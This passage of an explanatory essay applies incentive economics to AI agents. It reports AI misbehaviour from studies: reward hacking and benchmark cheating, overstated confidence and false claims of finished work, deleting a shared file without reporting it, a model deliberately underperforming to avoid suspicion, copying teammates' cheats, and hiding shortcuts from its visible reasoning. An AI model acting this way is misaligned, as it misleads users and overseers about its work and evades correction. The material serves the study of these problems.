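Researchers have more recently looked for early measures that capture more of what teachers do. Kirabo Jackson's *What Do Test Scores Miss?* (2018) used records of ninth-grade pupils in North Carolina to estimate each teacher's effect on absences, suspensions, grades and whether pupils moved up to tenth grade on time. The teachers who improved this behavior often did not raise test scores, and teachers' effects on behavior predicted whether pupils finished high school better than their effects on test scores did. With both kinds of measure, Jackson could predict more than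 twice as much of the variation in teachers' long-run effects as with test scores alone.

Nathan Petek and Nolan Pope found a similar pattern among more than a million pupils in Los Angeles. In *The Multidimensional Impact of Teachers on Students* (2023), they simulated replacing the lowest-rated 5 percent of teachers. For most later outcomes, choosing those teachers by their pupils' test scores and behavior produced a benefit over 50 percent larger than choosing them by test scores alone.

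Another approach is to wait a little longer before rating teachers. In *Making Teaching Last* (2021), Gilraine and Pope rated teachers by how their former pupils scored in later years, under other teachers. These ratings predicted long-run outcomes better than ratings based on scores in the year the teacher taught them. They are also harder to game, because coaching pupils for one year's exam does little for their results two years later.

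The behavior measures have been tested less. Teachers had little reason to manipulate them while only researchers were using them to rate teachers. If a district tied pay to these measures, a teacher could improve her record by giving higher grades or not reporting pupils who misbehave, both of which would be much easier than changing how pupils behave.

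## Do these models apply to AI agents?

Suppose the maintainer leaves and her employer gives her job to an AI coding agent. The agent's developer trained it on thousands of programming tasks and scored each attempt by whether the code passed a set of tests. The tests take minutes to run and do not measure how easy the code will be to change in two years, so the developer has the same kind of measure as the maintainer's employer. But the agent earns no salary, never gets tired and has no career in the usual sense, so a theory of human workers may not apply to it.

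### What corresponds to pay, effort and hiring

An agent of this kind is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. In reinforcement learning, the network attempts a task many times and a grader gives each attempt a score, called the reward. Training software then adjusts the numbers to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

| In the economic models | For an AI agent | How close the match is |
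|---|---|---|
| Pay for a measured result | Reward during training | Close, but the reward stops when training ends |
| Costly effort | Limited computation, such as a cap on the length of an answer | Close when the cap binds |
| Hiring and promotion | Choosing which version of a network to release or use | Close |
| Fatigue and job satisfaction | Habits from earlier training | Loose |
| Fixed salary | None | – |
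| Dislike of risk | None | – |

Even without fatigue, limited computation causes effort substitution, because work on one task leaves less computation for others. If the agent can write 10,000 words of reasoning and code before it has to stop, every thousand it uses for tidying leaves a thousand fewer for features. The closest human case is Holmstrom and Milgrom's house contractor, for whom the burden of work depends only on his total hours.

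The theory is simpler for AI agents because a developer does not have to compensate a network for risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus therefore reduces to its numerator, which is the value of measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. Noisy rewards still slow training, because it takes more attempts to tell good ones from lucky ones.

A fixed salary would have no effect on an AI agent trained with GRPO, a common method that compares several attempts at the same task and makes the better ones more likely. Adding ten points to every reward leaves the comparison unchanged. The usual version also divides by the spread of the scores, so doubling every reward has no effect either. The strength of an incentive then depends on how much one part of the reward counts relative to the others.

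The most important difference is that training changes the agent itself, while pay leaves a worker's character mostly unchanged. A coding agent receives no reward while working for a customer, but it keeps the habits that earned reward in training, so the customer cannot discourage them by cancelling a bonus, as an employer might.

### Why a network responds to incentives

Economists assume that an agent understands her contract and chooses what is best for her. A network can come to behave as though it had done this without understanding its reward, because training selects among behaviors it already shows. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, examines why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning and which training pressures cause the change. A trait can be any property of a network's behavior, such as flattering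 users. The paper introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring these training pressures.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, work on the same problem and derive a short formula that biologists know as the Price equation. For a trait that an observer can recognize from the attempt alone,

change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, s),

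where s is the amount of the trait in an attempt and ω is the factor by which a training step changes that attempt's probability. The covariance is positive if attempts with more of the trait tend to become more likely.

Suppose the coding agent tidies the code in 40 of 100 attempts at a task, and that tidying leaves it less room to finish the feature. Ten of the 40 tidy attempts pass the tests, as do 30 of the 60 untidy ones. A training step then makes every passing attempt 1.3 times as likely and every failing attempt 0.8 times as likely. Tidy attempts now make up 10 × 1.3 + 30 × 0.8 = 37 percent of the total, down from 40. Tidying became rarer because tidy attempts passed less often, even though the grader never penalized tidying itself. A feature bonus produced the same shift in the maintainer's work, but nobody in this example made a choice.

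The formula holds for any change in the probabilities, whatever caused it, so experiments have to show which traits go along with reward in practice. Soubki and his coauthors trained a small language model, with half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a suggested answer from another person, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They varied how often the suggestions were right during training, from 10 to 90 percent of the time, then tested the resulting models on 512 questions with wrong suggestions. Copying had gone along with reward for models trained on suggestions that were right at least half the time, and these models followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test.

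Selection can also act only on behavior that already occurs, a limit the economic models lack. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each, Soubki and colleagues found that a trait correlated with reward could not spread if no response displayed it. A network will learn to split features only if some of its attempts already do, whereas a programmer can start on the first day, after reading her new contract.

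The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) provides evidence consistent with this from larger-scale training. It describes 318 training runs in which the developers predicted how behavior would change. How common a behavior was before reinforcement learning helped predict the change, but the predictions improved when the developers also used the advantage that the reward gave the behavior. In their equation, the reward rises in proportion to the spread of scores among attempts at the same task, so learning stops once all the attempts score alike. After the developers fitted one constant on a single run, predicted and actual gains correlated at 0.79.

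Some networks may respond to incentives more as the economic account describes. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a network reasons about what would score well and acts on the answer. A reward-seeker might decline to cheat on a test because it expects the grader to notice, but it could start cheating once it concluded that nobody was checking. It could also respond to an incentive that was not in its training, much as the programmer responds to a new contract.

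The post *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to suggest when this might develop. A network can do well by learning a separate skill for each kind of task, or by learning to work out what the grader rewards, which may help on all of them. In the model, more varied training favors the second if thinking about the grader gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the separate skills do. The post warns against taking the details seriously because the model makes unrealistic assumptions. One is that getting better at doing a task directly never helps the network do it by reasoning about the grader.

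Researchers disagree about how common reward-seeking is. Meinke thinks current models have mostly converged on it. Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for it by taking versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training and teaching each one that its grader and some other authority wanted different things. Later versions sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect with Olmo 3, whose developer published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. This suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seekers, though one failed replication on a different model does not refute the first result.

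### Wang and Huang's model

Researchers had begun adapting principal-agent theory to AI before there was much evidence of this kind. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell modeled an agent whose reward covers only some of the things its principal values, in a world with limited resources. They found conditions under which an agent that keeps optimizing this incomplete reward makes the principal worse off without limit. In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues formally defined reward hacking. They called a substitute reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward, and showed that this condition is extremely hard to meet when an agent can adopt any behavior.

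*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory to AI more directly. In its model, an agent's work has N qualities, such as features and maintainability, and a grader scores only K of them (K < N). The agent divides a fixed amount of computation among all N qualities, with diminishing returns on each. The principal weights quality i by wᵢ, and the grader weights each quality it scores by rᵢ.

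The agent behaves as though it were maximizing a mixture of the two, with these weights:

- λ·rᵢ + (1 − λ)·wᵢ for a quality that the grader scores
- (1 − λ)·wᵢ for a quality that it does not

The alignment gap, λ, is a number between 0 and 1. Near 0 the agent behaves as though it shared the principal's goals, and near 1 it follows only the score. The term 1 − λ plays the same role as job satisfaction in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, because it is the only source of effort on anything unmeasured. Wang and Huang would estimate λ by comparing an agent's behavior with and without evaluation. This comparison could wrongly show no gap for a reward-seeker that suspects a hidden grader in both situations.

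The main result is that the agent puts too little effort into unscored qualities. The ratio of the agent's weight to the principal's is 1 − λ for every unscored quality and higher for every scored one. With a fixed budget, the agent shifts effort toward the qualities with higher ratios.

For example, suppose features and maintainability each have a true weight of 1, the grader scores only features, with a weight of 1, and λ is ½. The agent's weights are then 1 for features and ½ for maintainability. If each quality equals the square root of the effort put into it, the agent divides its effort in proportion to the squares of these weights, spending 80 percent of its budget on features and 20 percent on maintainability. The ideal split is 50–50, but the lost value is only about 5 percent because each extra unit of effort helps less than the last.

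### Does the proof show that distortion is inevitable?

The proof is correct for the model, but the model assumes more than its axioms state. The relevant axiom requires only that the evaluation have fewer dimensions than the work. A single score that exactly equals the work's true value satisfies this axiom because it has one dimension. An agent trained on that score would divide its effort ideally, so the axiom alone does not imply distortion. The distortion follows from a further assumption that the grader leaves some qualities out of the score entirely.

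Wang and Huang anticipate the objection that one overall score could cover everything. They reply that an agent can improve a single score in only one direction, which leaves every other direction uncontrolled. But if true value rises fastest in that same direction, the principal doesn't need to control the others, because the angle between the measure and the goal, in Baker's terms, is zero. No real grader is that good, so some distortion is likely in practice, but its size depends on the angle and not on how many numbers the grader produces.

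The paper also proposes a "distortion index", the agent's weight on a quality divided by the principal's. A developer could calculate it before releasing an agent because the developer can inspect the grader, whereas an employer rarely knows exactly what drives a performance rating. Wang and Huang suggest the index could explain sycophancy, in which an agent tells users what they want to hear. If human raters cannot always tell a pleasing wrong answer from an unwelcome correct one, a grader trained on their ratings will give too much weight to pleasing people.

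The index is useful, but the paper uses the wrong threshold. It concludes that a scored quality gets too much effort if its index is above 1 and too little if it is below 1. In the example, features have an index of 1, yet they get 80 percent of the budget instead of 50. If the grader lowered the weight on features to 0.8, their index would fall to 0.9 and they would still get 76 percent. The correct threshold is the ratio of two multipliers, which measure how much one more unit of budget would add to the agent's objective and to the principal's ideal result. That ratio is about 0.79 with the original weight and 0.73 with the lower one.

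The paper's claim that a quality with a higher index gets more effort also fails unless the principal weights all the qualities equally. Suppose the true weights are 4 for correctness and 1 for formatting, and the grader uses 4 and 2. With λ at ½, correctness has an index of 1 and formatting has an index of 1.5. But the agent's weights are 4 and 1.5, so it puts about seven times as much effort into correctness. A developer can use the index to see which qualities get more effort than their true weights justify, but has to know the true weights to see where most of the effort goes.

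### Do more tools make gaming worse?

Coding agents can search the web, run programs and edit files, and Wang and Huang argue that each tool makes evaluation harder. Every tool adds at least one quality to evaluate, namely whether the agent uses it correctly. Some pairs of tools add another, such as whether the agent uses a search result properly when it edits a file. If every pair adds one, ten tools create at least 55 qualities and a hundred create at least 5,050. A developer who can score only one quality per tool would cover 18 percent of the 55 and 2 percent of the 5,050.

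The arithmetic supports the claim that coverage shrinks, at least if one counts qualities this way. Wang and Huang accept that the count depends on how an analyst divides up the work, and that effort on a scored quality can improve related ones. A test of the finished program would also catch many mistakes in passing results between tools, even if nobody had listed those mistakes in advance.

The main result shows that there is some distortion but not that it grows as coverage falls, so their further inference that gaming becomes more severe without bound does not follow. The table extends the earlier example to more qualities, all of equal true weight, with the grader still scoring only one.

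| Number of qualities | Share the grader scores | Value lost if the grader's weight stays at 1 | Value lost if its weight equals the number of qualities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 5% | 11% |
| 10 | 10% | 4% | 45% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.5% | 80% |

If the grader's weight stays at 1, the loss shrinks as coverage falls, because the one distorted quality matters less and less. But if the weight grows with the number of qualities, the loss becomes very large, so the size of the loss depends on how strongly training rewards the few qualities the grader scores. Even then, the loss cannot exceed the total value, because quality in this model never falls below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell got unlimited losses by letting the neglected qualities keep getting worse.

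The paper suggests testing this by giving the same network more tools and seeing whether the qualities that nobody scores deteriorate, but it reports no results. It also says developers should improve evaluation and reduce the alignment gap together because the two are complements, but in its own model they are closer to substitutes. If λ were zero, the agent would do ideal work however little the grader scored, so better evaluation would add nothing.

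Wang and Huang end their argument with a conjecture that an agent might move from a "Goodhart regime" to a "Campbell regime" as it becomes more capable. In the first, the agent shifts effort toward whatever the grader scores, and in the second it also makes its work harder to assess. A weak agent gains more by spending its limited computation on the task than on confusing the grader. As it becomes more capable, extra work on the task improves its score by less and less, so at some point it might gain more by confusing the grader. A more capable agent could then be worse for its principal. Wang and Huang compare this to Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong.

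The argument for a threshold is incomplete because it does not show that the advantage of confusing the grader keeps growing after it first appears. It also assumes that evaluation never improves as agents become more capable, although a developer could use more capable AI systems as graders. The name is a little misleading too, because Campbell's police officers needed only control of the records and little chance of being caught, and an AI agent of modest ability might have both.

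### When an agent reports its own confidence

People can influence an agent through reward in training, and also by choosing whether to keep using it. An agent with a bad reputation, or whoever profits from it, could lose future work. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies whether this risk is enough to keep an agent honest about its chances of success.

In their model, a user has a series of tasks, each of which she can do herself or delegate to an agent. Suppose a finished feature is worth 10 to her, writing it herself costs 6 and always works, and the agent charges 2 whether or not it succeeds. Doing the work herself leaves her with 4. Delegating leaves her, on average, with 10 times the chance of success, minus 2, so she should delegate only if that chance is above 60 percent. The agent knows whether a task is easy for it, with a 90 percent chance of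 success, or hard, with a 20 percent chance, and it reports either high or low confidence. She doesn't know whether the agent is capable or whether it is honest, and she sees how it does on a task only if she delegates that task.

Honest reporting by every agent cannot last. If the user believed that all agents were honest, she would treat a failure after a confident report as bad luck on an easy task. An agent facing a hard task could then report high confidence, collect the fee, and lose no reputation when it failed. Arghal and his coauthors prove this for a two-period game, after excluding outcomes in which both sides could do better in the last period. The maintainer has a similar incentive in her career, since she would have a reason to start splitting features if employers expected no splitting.

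How often the agent exaggerates depends on what it would lose by failing. If one failure would lose it the next fee, exaggerating on a hard task earns a fee now but carries an 80 percent risk of losing the next one. The agent exaggerates every time if it values the current fee at more than 80 percent of the next. A more patient agent exaggerates on only some hard tasks. An agent trusted enough to keep the next fee after a failure always exaggerates, so a good reputation can weaken the incentive for honesty that reputation is supposed to provide.

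Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's role and gave it its true probability of success on each task. Across 100 combinations of user beliefs and patience, the model reported high confidence on 56 percent of the tasks it would probably fail. It almost never understated its confidence on easy tasks. It exaggerated less than the theory predicts. Where the only equilibrium was to report high confidence every time, it did so on only about 72 percent of hard tasks. One reason is that it estimated a 68 percent chance that the user would accept a confident report, when she was certain to accept.

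The 56 percent includes situations in which the user would not have delegated whatever the agent reported, so incentives cannot explain all of it. A second test, with real mathematics questions, gives better evidence because it compared the same model inside and outside the game. The model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 10 percentage points outside the game and by 19 points inside it. Its reports were also less informative inside the game. When it reported at least 90 percent confidence, it was right 74 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent outside.

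Using the behavior measured in the first test, the researchers calculate that a user who believes the agent's reports loses 68 percent of what she could have gained from an honest agent. Most of this loss remains even if she knows exactly how the agent exaggerates, because it gives high reports for both easy and hard tasks, and she can't use them to tell the tasks apart. The user in these experiments was a mathematical rule and the researchers supplied the incentives, so the result shows how a language model can behave in that position, but not how often real assistants exaggerate to win work.

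### Reputation without a lasting identity

The Confidence Game and Holmstrom's career model both assume that an agent's current results will affect how people judge that agent later. This is normally true of a programmer but may not be true of an AI agent, which its developer can copy, replace or rename.

Copying makes a network's ability easier to judge, because users can pool the results of every copy. It also weakens each copy's incentive to do good work and strengthens the developer's. Suppose there are n copies with the same ability, and the other assumptions are the same as for the maintainer's two-year career. If one copy produces an extra unit of output, users raise the price they will pay for each copy next year by 1/(n + 1). With a single copy the increase is 0.5, the same as for the maintainer. With 99 copies it is 0.01, so a copy that cared only about its own fees would have almost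 no reason to make the effort. A developer who collects the fees of all 99 copies would gain 0.99, and can respond to this incentive by changing how the network is trained.

A network that its developer will replace next month has no more reason to make an effort than the maintainer in her last year, unless training has led it to act as though its successor's reputation mattered. Its record is also only indirect evidence about the successor, which may have different strengths. Users then have to judge the developer's general ability to train good networks, and each new release gives them fresh evidence about it. This sustains the developer's incentive to make an effort, as in Holmstrom's version with changing ability.

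Renaming lets an agent escape a bad record, but it harms newcomers. Suppose that half of 100 new agents are able, and that able agents succeed 80 percent of the time and the others 40 percent. After one task each, 40 agents have failed, and only ten of those are able. If all 40 come back under new names alongside another 100 newcomers, users face 140 unknown agents, of which 60, or 43 percent, are able. Users will trust every unknown agent less than before, including those that really are new. An agent with a good record has no reason to change its name, so a long record becomes more valuable.

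These examples suggest that the developer's reputation matters most. The developer receives the fee, decides what to reward in training and usually outlasts any version of its network. Arghal and colleagues note that nobody has to intend the exaggeration, since training on human feedback can produce manipulative behavior by itself. A developer that cares about its reputation has a reason to look for such behavior and remove it. But the Confidence Game's warning applies to developers too, because users who already trust a company are more likely to blame a failure on bad luck.

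A developer's reputation also protects only the qualities that users can see and trace to its product. If the coding agent leaves behind code that is hard to change, the employer will find out in about two years. By then he may have used several versions from more than one developer on the same files, and he will have trouble telling which one caused the problem.

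## What do AI agents do when they are scored on early or partial results?

The economic models predict that an agent trained on an early score will raise it partly at the expense of whatever the score leaves out. Testing this requires the final outcome, which may take years in a real business. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) avoids the wait by introducing SMB Bench, a simulation in which an AI agent runs a produce wholesaler's buying desk for 90 days.

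### How today's orders come back later

Each morning the agent reads the wholesaler's sales records, compares suppliers' prices and orders from a range of 18 to 20 perishable products. The wholesaler sells these to walk-in shoppers and to six restaurants and caterers. The agent has no memory of previous days beyond the business's records and its own notes.

Sales records understate demand when a product runs out, because they show only what people bought. If a product sold 9 kilograms on a day when the shelf was empty for 8 of the 16 opening hours, demand was probably about 18 kilograms. An agent that plans for 9 will run out again. It can cover a restaurant's missing items by buying them locally at about 2.5 times the wholesale price, but that leaves less cash for future stock.

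Suppose a restaurant orders $100 of produce a day, which costs the wholesaler $70, and a tenth of the order is missing. Buying the missing produce locally would cost about $18, and it sells for $10, so the wholesaler would lose about $8 a day. The agent can save about $160 by leaving the restaurant short for three weeks. But in some of the simulated quarters, a customer who receives a tenth too little for three weeks cuts its orders by two thirds. The wholesaler then loses $20 of profit a day, which cancels the saving in little more than a week, though a score for a single morning would include only the saving.

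SMB Bench grades the agent once, on how much the value of the business changed over the quarter. The grader writes off stock that will spoil before anyone buys it and deducts a reserve for customers whose orders have shrunk, so an agent gains nothing by neglecting customers in the last weeks.

### Better scores and a worse business

Bansal and colleagues first trained an agent on a single skill, reordering onions, before training one on longer stretches of the quarter. They scored each morning's order separately, comparing it with what a fixed buying rule would have done. The scores rose reliably on the business used for training, but its value over the full 90 days fell, and the gains did not carry over to other businesses.

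Onions share trucks, storage and cash with everything else the wholesaler sells. The score rewarded large onion orders and did not account for what they displaced. In early versions, the warehouse refused up to 306 cases a quarter.

Baker's model of distortion predicts this result when the actions that raise a measure also reduce value. The behavior counts as gaming, although nothing suggests that the agent tried to mislead anyone. Bansal and colleagues report the direction of both changes but not their size, so the experiment gives little indication of how much harm such a score would do.

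Bansal and colleagues give figures for a second failure. They trained a model to imitate 65,235 actions from 44 highly profitable runs. Its error in predicting actions from runs it had not seen fell from 0.499 to 0.273. But when it took control of 24 simulated businesses on day 60, it broke down in 17 of them through errors such as malformed commands, and it never earned more than the agent it had replaced. Prediction error was a poor guide to business performance even without any gaming, as sometimes happens with surrogate measures in medicine. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the model copied the actions of stronger agents without the private reasoning behind them, which the public records leave out.

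A score based on final profit can also reward the wrong behavior. In one version of the training, four attempts started from the same morning, and each was scored on its profit minus the average profit of the other three. A crash counted as a loss of $65,000. If one attempt crashes and the other three each lose $20,000, each survivor is compared with an average loss of $35,000. Each survivor therefore scores 15,000, and training makes all three losing attempts more likely. Over six rounds, the agent's responses more than doubled in length and the share of attempts it completed fell from 100 to 50 percent. The last two rounds also began earlier in the quarter, which may explain part of the fall.

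### Doing badly on the right measure

Bansal and colleagues also ran 16 leading models on SMB Bench without training them further. These agents had no partial score to game because they were graded on the final result. Only three earned more on average than the fixed buying rule, which estimates demand from the past 14 days.

| Buyer | Average profit, normal quarters | Average profit, changed quarters | Average profit, all quarters |
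|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10,145 | $6,551 | $7,749 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $9,346 | $6,881 | $7,703 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $12,545 | $4,640 | $7,275 |
| Fixed buying rule | $10,051 | $4,592 | $6,412 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,401 | −$3,340 | $907 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $7,745 | −$8,426 | −$3,036 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −$117 | −$12,942 | −$8,667 |

In the changed quarters, customers order less later if they receive too little, and in half of these quarters the cheapest supplier also becomes unreliable after three weeks. Claude Opus 5.5 finished $650 behind the rule in normal quarters and about $7,900 behind it in changed ones, so it struggled mostly with delayed consequences. GPT-6 Luna did badly in both kinds of quarter. A scripted buyer that followed experienced wholesalers' practices averaged $10,795, more than any of the models.

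The agents often noticed a problem and then did little about it. In 107 of 136 cases where an agent had written down its own demand forecast, it stocked less than 60 percent of that amount. Across nine of the models, shortages drove customers away in 323 quarters. The models noted the connection in 69 of those quarters and protected every customer within three days of the note in only 12. Claude Opus 5.5 attributed falling orders to outside causes on day 33 of one quarter and did not start protecting customers until day 71.

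Gaming cannot explain these results, because the agents did badly on what determined their grade. The multitask model does not predict them either, because it assumes that an agent rewarded for the final outcome will pursue it competently. The agents may have learned to favor immediate results from earlier training on shorter tasks, but the experiment does not test this.

Agents showed similar weaknesses in other simulations. *RetailBench* (2026) reports that agents running a shop with late deliveries and aging stock lacked a consistent long-term policy and often made decisions on incomplete evidence. In *MerchantBench* (2026), eight models running an online shop performed well below a human baseline.

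In one small test, training on the final result helped an agent act on what it already noticed. Bansal and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, on profit at the end of the quarter and then gave it a business it had not seen. It recognized the effect of empty shelves about as often as before, in roughly 85 percent of cases, but it withdrew protection from customers an average of 1.0 times a quarter, down from 5.8. Its average result improved by $1,489, with a standard error of $1,133, but was still a loss. It now protected its customers but kept too little stock, and spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency purchases.

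### Code that passes its tests

*Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examines whether people would want to keep code that passes its tests. SWE-bench Verified uses automated tests to check whether an agent has solved each of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. METR paid four maintainers of three of these projects to review 296 patches by AI agents as they would review any other contribution. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

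Reviewers disagree, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. The reviewers approved only 68 percent of these, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 68 percent. An approval rate of 34 percent, for example, became 50 percent. After this adjustment, approval rates were about 24 percentage points lower than test scores, and about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

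Some of the rejected patches were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or did not solve the problem. The tests therefore measured only part of what maintainers want, which makes distortion possible. But METR did not vary how much reward the agents got for passing tests, so it cannot show that they gave up quality to pass. The agents may not have known the conventions, and unlike human contributors, they got no feedback or second attempt. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults.

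Campbell's law implies that the gap between test scores and approval rates should widen as developers try harder to raise test scores. Approval rates did improve more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year. But this difference is only marginally significant, and it shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, among models that were the best available when released. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the size of the gap may have changed since.

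Code that passes review after one patch may still become hard to change over later revisions. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) comes closer to what maintainers face by having agents repeatedly extend their own code as the requirements change. In most runs, the code became more repetitive and more of its complexity ended up in a few large functions. One would expect this deterioration if agents are not rewarded for tidying, but the benchmark does not compare agents trained with and without such a reward, so it cannot establish the cause.

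Coding activity is an even earlier measure than passing tests. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads.

This gap could arise without gaming, because someone also has to decide what to build, review the code and test the product. Suppose writing code takes 36 percent of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as productive while everything else stays the same. The time per release falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77 percent of what it was, so a company can produce 30 percent more releases. The work that AI didn't speed up could therefore account for the whole gap. Even so, an employer who judged AI by the amount of code it produced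 would greatly overestimate its value.

### How often agents cheat

Cheating is easier to recognize than neglected quality, because it usually breaks a rule or defeats the purpose of the task. The security company Gray Swan tests how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026 the share was 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the highest share was 62.8 percent, for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

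Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that undermines that goal. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. As with the eye hospital's short waits for new patients, the improvement was real, but the harm was to something the measure left out.

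AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested five models on cybersecurity exercises earlier in the year. It counted an action as cheating if it went outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule. All five models cheated without being prompted to, at rates from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4, according to *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news article (茄子, 2026). These are minimum figures, because AISI used an AI monitor that may have missed some cases. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked.

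Some of the agents searched online for existing solutions. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this "solution contamination" when an agent gets information it would not have in the situation the test is meant to imitate. The score then overstates what the agent can do, much as Texarkana's contractors inflated pupils' scores by teaching them the answers.

The rates from Gray Swan and AISI are not comparable because the tasks and definitions differ. They show that agents game measures, but neither tester varied the incentive, so they do not show that stronger incentives lead to more gaming. The rates also do not support Wang and Huang's conjecture that more capable agents will turn to defeating their evaluation, since one of the most capable models had Gray Swan's lowest rate, though a model that is good at cheating might escape detection. Anthropic has documented a Claude Mythos model that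 gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks."

Agents also misreport their work outside evaluations, where no score depends on it. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe cases of overstated success in about 2 percent of 8,600 real coding sessions. One agent failed to convert a test to a new format, deleted it, and then announced that it had converted the tests. This fits the prediction that habits learned in training persist after the reward stops, though Zhang's data cannot show where the habit came from.

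### Copying a teammate's cheat

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) varied the circumstances in which agents worked. The experiments put more than 20,000 agents, based on six leading models, into teams whose members could see each other's submissions. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheating submission accepted, 94 percent cheated.

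Vaid showed agents a teammate's cheat and changed only its label. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labeled "rejected," which an agent that responds only to incentives should not do. Nearly all copied it when it was labeled "accepted," so the expected reward did matter, but much of the effect came from seeing the cheat at all. The cheating also carried over to a different problem with no earlier submissions to copy, where 70 percent of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had not.

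Vaid's agents learned to cheat from each other without further training. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model does not account for this imitation, because it assumes the agent already knows every way of raising the measure. Selection during training does not explain it either, because selection can only reinforce behavior that already occurs.

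### Does training teach a network to please its grader?

A network that does what its grader rewards behaves the same as one that does what its developer intends, as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished the two by changing what a network believed about its grader.

Researchers generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company style guides, about coding preferences. They trained one copy of a network on documents in which OpenAI's grader preferred double quotation marks and users preferred single ones, and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If both copies write code in the style their documents attributed to the grader, the network is following the grader's preferences over the users'. The documents never described an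 AI acting on these preferences, so the network had no example to imitate.

Apollo Research and OpenAI ran this test on o3. Højmark and colleagues used four versions, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions shifted toward the grader, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The results changed much less when the conflict was between two of those three, such as users and leadership, so later versions had not simply become more responsive to whatever they read.

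The researchers then tested honesty instead of the use of quotation marks. The agent has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it cannot finish the task without it. In each set of documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader wanted.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
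|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Compared with the early version, the late version was much more honest when it believed the grader valued honesty and much less honest when it believed the opposite. A developer who tested it only with a grader known to reward honesty would have thought training had made it more honest.

The method also identified models that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. On short programming tasks, changing the grader's supposed preference shifted the behavior of the open model gpt-oss-120b by 33 percentage points on average, and that of a version trained to cheat by 86 points. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15 after such training.

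These results support the prediction that a network can respond to a new incentive before it has received any reward under it, as a worker can respond to a new contract. It is unclear how common this is. The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and the increase was weak or uncertain on some of the tests. The attempt to find the same effect in Olmo 3 failed.

### When Google penalized the evidence

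Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it to look for shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

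Attempts that took a shortcut lost reward only if they discussed it, so training made silence more common without the model needing to plan any concealment. Anyone who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have overestimated the improvement. The figures support Campbell's claim that pressure corrupts the indicator, but they do not show that the model's work got worse, as his other claim would predict.

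### Tuning models for a leaderboard

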